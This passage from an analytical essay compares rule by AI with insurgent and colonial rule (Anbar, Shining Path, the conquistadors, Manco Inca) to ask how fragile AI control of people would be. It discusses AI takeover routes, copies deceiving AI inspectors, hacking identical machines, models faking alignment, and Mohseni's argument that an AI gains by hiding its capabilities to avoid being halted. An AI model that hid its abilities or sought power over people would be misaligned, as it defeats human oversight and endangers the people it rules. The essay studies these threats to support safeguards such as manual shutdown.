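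Veitch (2025) takes nearly the opposite view in *Algorithmic A-Legality*. He argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because their power relies on threats and on virtues such as loyalty and sacrifice. A state cannot jail an AI agent or frighten it into confessing, and the agent can only simulate loyalty to the party or the nation. He also expects autonomous systems to develop in ways that rulers cannot predict.

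Much of this disagreement is about the word "loyalty". A ruler needs guards who keep guarding, whatever they feel, and a machine with no feelings about the regime would have none about its victims either. Veitch is right that threats and medals would be useless, but rulers use them because human guards have interests of their own. His stronger claim is that these systems will not reliably do what their rulers intend. If he is right, the snapshot may not help, because the ruler would first have to know that the model was perfectly loyal. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* itself cites experiments in which language models appear to fake the goals their developers want. Forethought adds that someone could secretly train a model to serve someone other than the ruler, and that inspectors might not find out.

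A frozen snapshot also cannot learn. The Islamic State, Shining Path and al-Shabaab all changed their methods after losing people or territory. A regime that wanted its AI guards to adapt to the rebels' tactics would have to update them, and every new version might differ from the loyal original in ways nobody had noticed.

Mohseni's result about this kind of drift concerns AI variants that keep resources other variants give to people, but the arithmetic also works for copies that cheat a ruling AI. Suppose loyal copies hand over a fifth of their resources to the ruler, disloyal copies keep everything, and copies multiply in proportion to what they keep. Other copies act as inspectors. If all the inspectors are loyal, they catch a disloyal copy half the time and confiscate everything it has. Disloyal inspectors catch nobody. Disloyalty then dies out if fewer than 60 percent of the copies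 are disloyal, since 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6, and takes over above that level. If loyal inspectors caught only a quarter of the disloyal copies, the tipping point would be 20 percent. So a ruler that polices its machines with similar machines could be very secure for a long time and then lose control quickly.

Hacking could have the same effect. Human garrisons usually desert a few at a time, but identical machines share the same flaws, so an attack that works on one may work on thousands. Forethought discusses this as a way for plotters to seize a state's military robots. Someone could also use it to free the people the robots were guarding, provided they had better hackers than the ruler.

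If a copy of the ruling AI deserted, that would not necessarily help anyone. A fighter who left Shining Path often had a village to go back to, and he needed the villagers' forgiveness, but a copy that deserted might want to rule in the AI's place. Staniland found that weak insurgent factions defect to whoever can protect them from their rivals, and people under an AI's control would have little protection to offer a copy.

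### The conquistadors and Manco Inca

Writers who worry about an AI takeover have also cited European conquests as a precedent. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, argues that a small force can sometimes conquer a large part of the world with only a moderate advantage in technology and cunning. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and by 1521 he had defeated the Aztec empire, which had several million people. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Europeans, had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513.

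Kokotajlo says he is not a historian, and he relied on Wikipedia for his summaries. He chose his cases because the conquerors won, so they cannot show how often small forces fail, although he points out that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas. After readers objected that disease explained much of the conquerors' success, he limited the lesson to times of chaos, but he withdrew that limit after reading three long history books. The limit still seems reasonable for two of the three cases. By his own account, civil war and plague had struck the Inca empire before Pizarro arrived, and smallpox spread through Mexico during Cortés's war. He says neither plague nor civil war played a part in Afonso's success.

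Who did the fighting matters most for the fragility argument. In the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, and he had gained allies among people who resented Aztec rule. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*, a textbook, says that Pizarro likewise formed alliances with local peoples on his way to Cuzco by exploiting the Incas' internal conflicts.

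In the conquest of Mexico, resentful subjects switched sides en masse and joined a powerful outsider to overthrow their rulers, much as the common account of Anbar would predict. The outsiders then broke their treaties and ruled their former allies. Kokotajlo imagines an AI version in which some people accept AI advisers, defeat the people who don't, and then find that the advisers are in charge. The fragility of human governments could therefore help an AI take power, but we could infer little from it about how hard the AI would be to remove afterwards.

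Manco Inca's revolt shows what removing a ruler could involve. The Spanish at first ruled Peru through puppet emperors, chiefly Manco. He escaped and raised a rebellion that besieged Cusco in 1536–7, according to World History Encyclopedia. His forces destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake the city. According to Kokotajlo, his followers' morale and loyalty then faded, and he gave up and retreated. The Spanish then fought one another while putting down further local rebellions, and by 1572 they dominated the region completely.

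Manco Inca had been the Spaniards' most important collaborator. When he turned on them he had an emperor's authority, and his revolt was large enough to defeat columns of soldiers. But no outside power protected the rebels, while the Spaniards received reinforcements from overseas. This fits the protection explanation, although Kokotajlo gives the revolt only a few sentences, and a historian might put more weight on supplies or on the local peoples who sided with Spain. The Spaniards' later quarrels did not free the people they ruled, which is also a reason not to expect rivalry between AIs to free anyone.

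### An AI that still needed human helpers

An AI that ruled through human police, technicians and officials would be in roughly the same position as AQI or Shining Path. Its helpers could leak information, refuse orders, strike or change sides. If it controlled only one region, outsiders could shelter the people who did. Its control would then be fragile in the same limited way as the insurgents', because a revolt could succeed if enough helpers coordinated and somebody strong enough protected them.

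Control by an AI might be less fragile because it could depend on different people. AQI and Shining Path relied on ordinary residents, who suffered from their rule. An AI might need only a few thousand engineers, and it could pay them well and leave their families alone while it mistreated everyone else. The tribes of Anbar turned on AQI partly because AQI was killing their own sheikhs, whereas the engineers would have to take risks for strangers.

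The other difference is how waiting affects people's leverage. Cautious sheikhs in Ramadi let Sattar take the early risks and lost little by waiting, because AQI was not becoming less dependent on them. If an AI is becoming more independent, people lose leverage the longer they wait. They may also misjudge how much they have left. Mohseni shows that if people would halt an AI once they recognised that it was highly capable, and if the AI gave up little enough by hiding its abilities, it would do better to hide them whether or not it shared human goals. The result also assumes that such AIs are not too common. People might then go on believing that the AI needed them for some time after it could manage alone.

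The best time to resist such an AI would therefore be early, when it had done the least harm and the fewest people saw a reason to fight. Insurgents' abuses helped persuade people to fight them, but by the time an AI's abuses were obvious, it might no longer need its human helpers.

### An AI that needed nobody

Once an AI could run its power plants, factories and armed forces without people, most of the argument for fragility would no longer apply. People could not hurt it by withholding help. It could watch them without employing informers, and it would have no human soldiers to feel ashamed. The decision rule from the earlier section would still describe a household's choice, but if the AI detected nearly every plot, reprisal would be almost certain, and even heavy abuse would seldom make turning against it worthwhile.

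If strong rivals to the AI survived elsewhere, the closest precedent would be Anbar under the Islamic State. The group massacred tribes that revolted alone, and it lost its towns only when armies attacked. People inside the AI's territory might help such an attack with information or sabotage, but the outcome would depend mostly on the attackers. If no rivals survived, neither the Iraqi nor the Peruvian case gives reason to expect a revolt to succeed.

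Even so, the AI's control might not be permanent or cruel. Its copies might diverge, or a software flaw might disable them all, and we can learn little about either from the history of insurgencies. The AI might also treat people well because it cared about them or because its goals were modest. In each case, the outcome for people would depend on how somebody had built the AI, and very little on how angry people were.

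Mohseni recommends preserving people's ability to impose costs on AI, and tracking how much of the labour, chips and power that AI uses still depends on people. A government could act on that advice now, for instance by making sure that people can shut down data centres by hand. A few officials and engineers could use that safeguard, so it would not require a population to rise against a ruler that was watching everyone.
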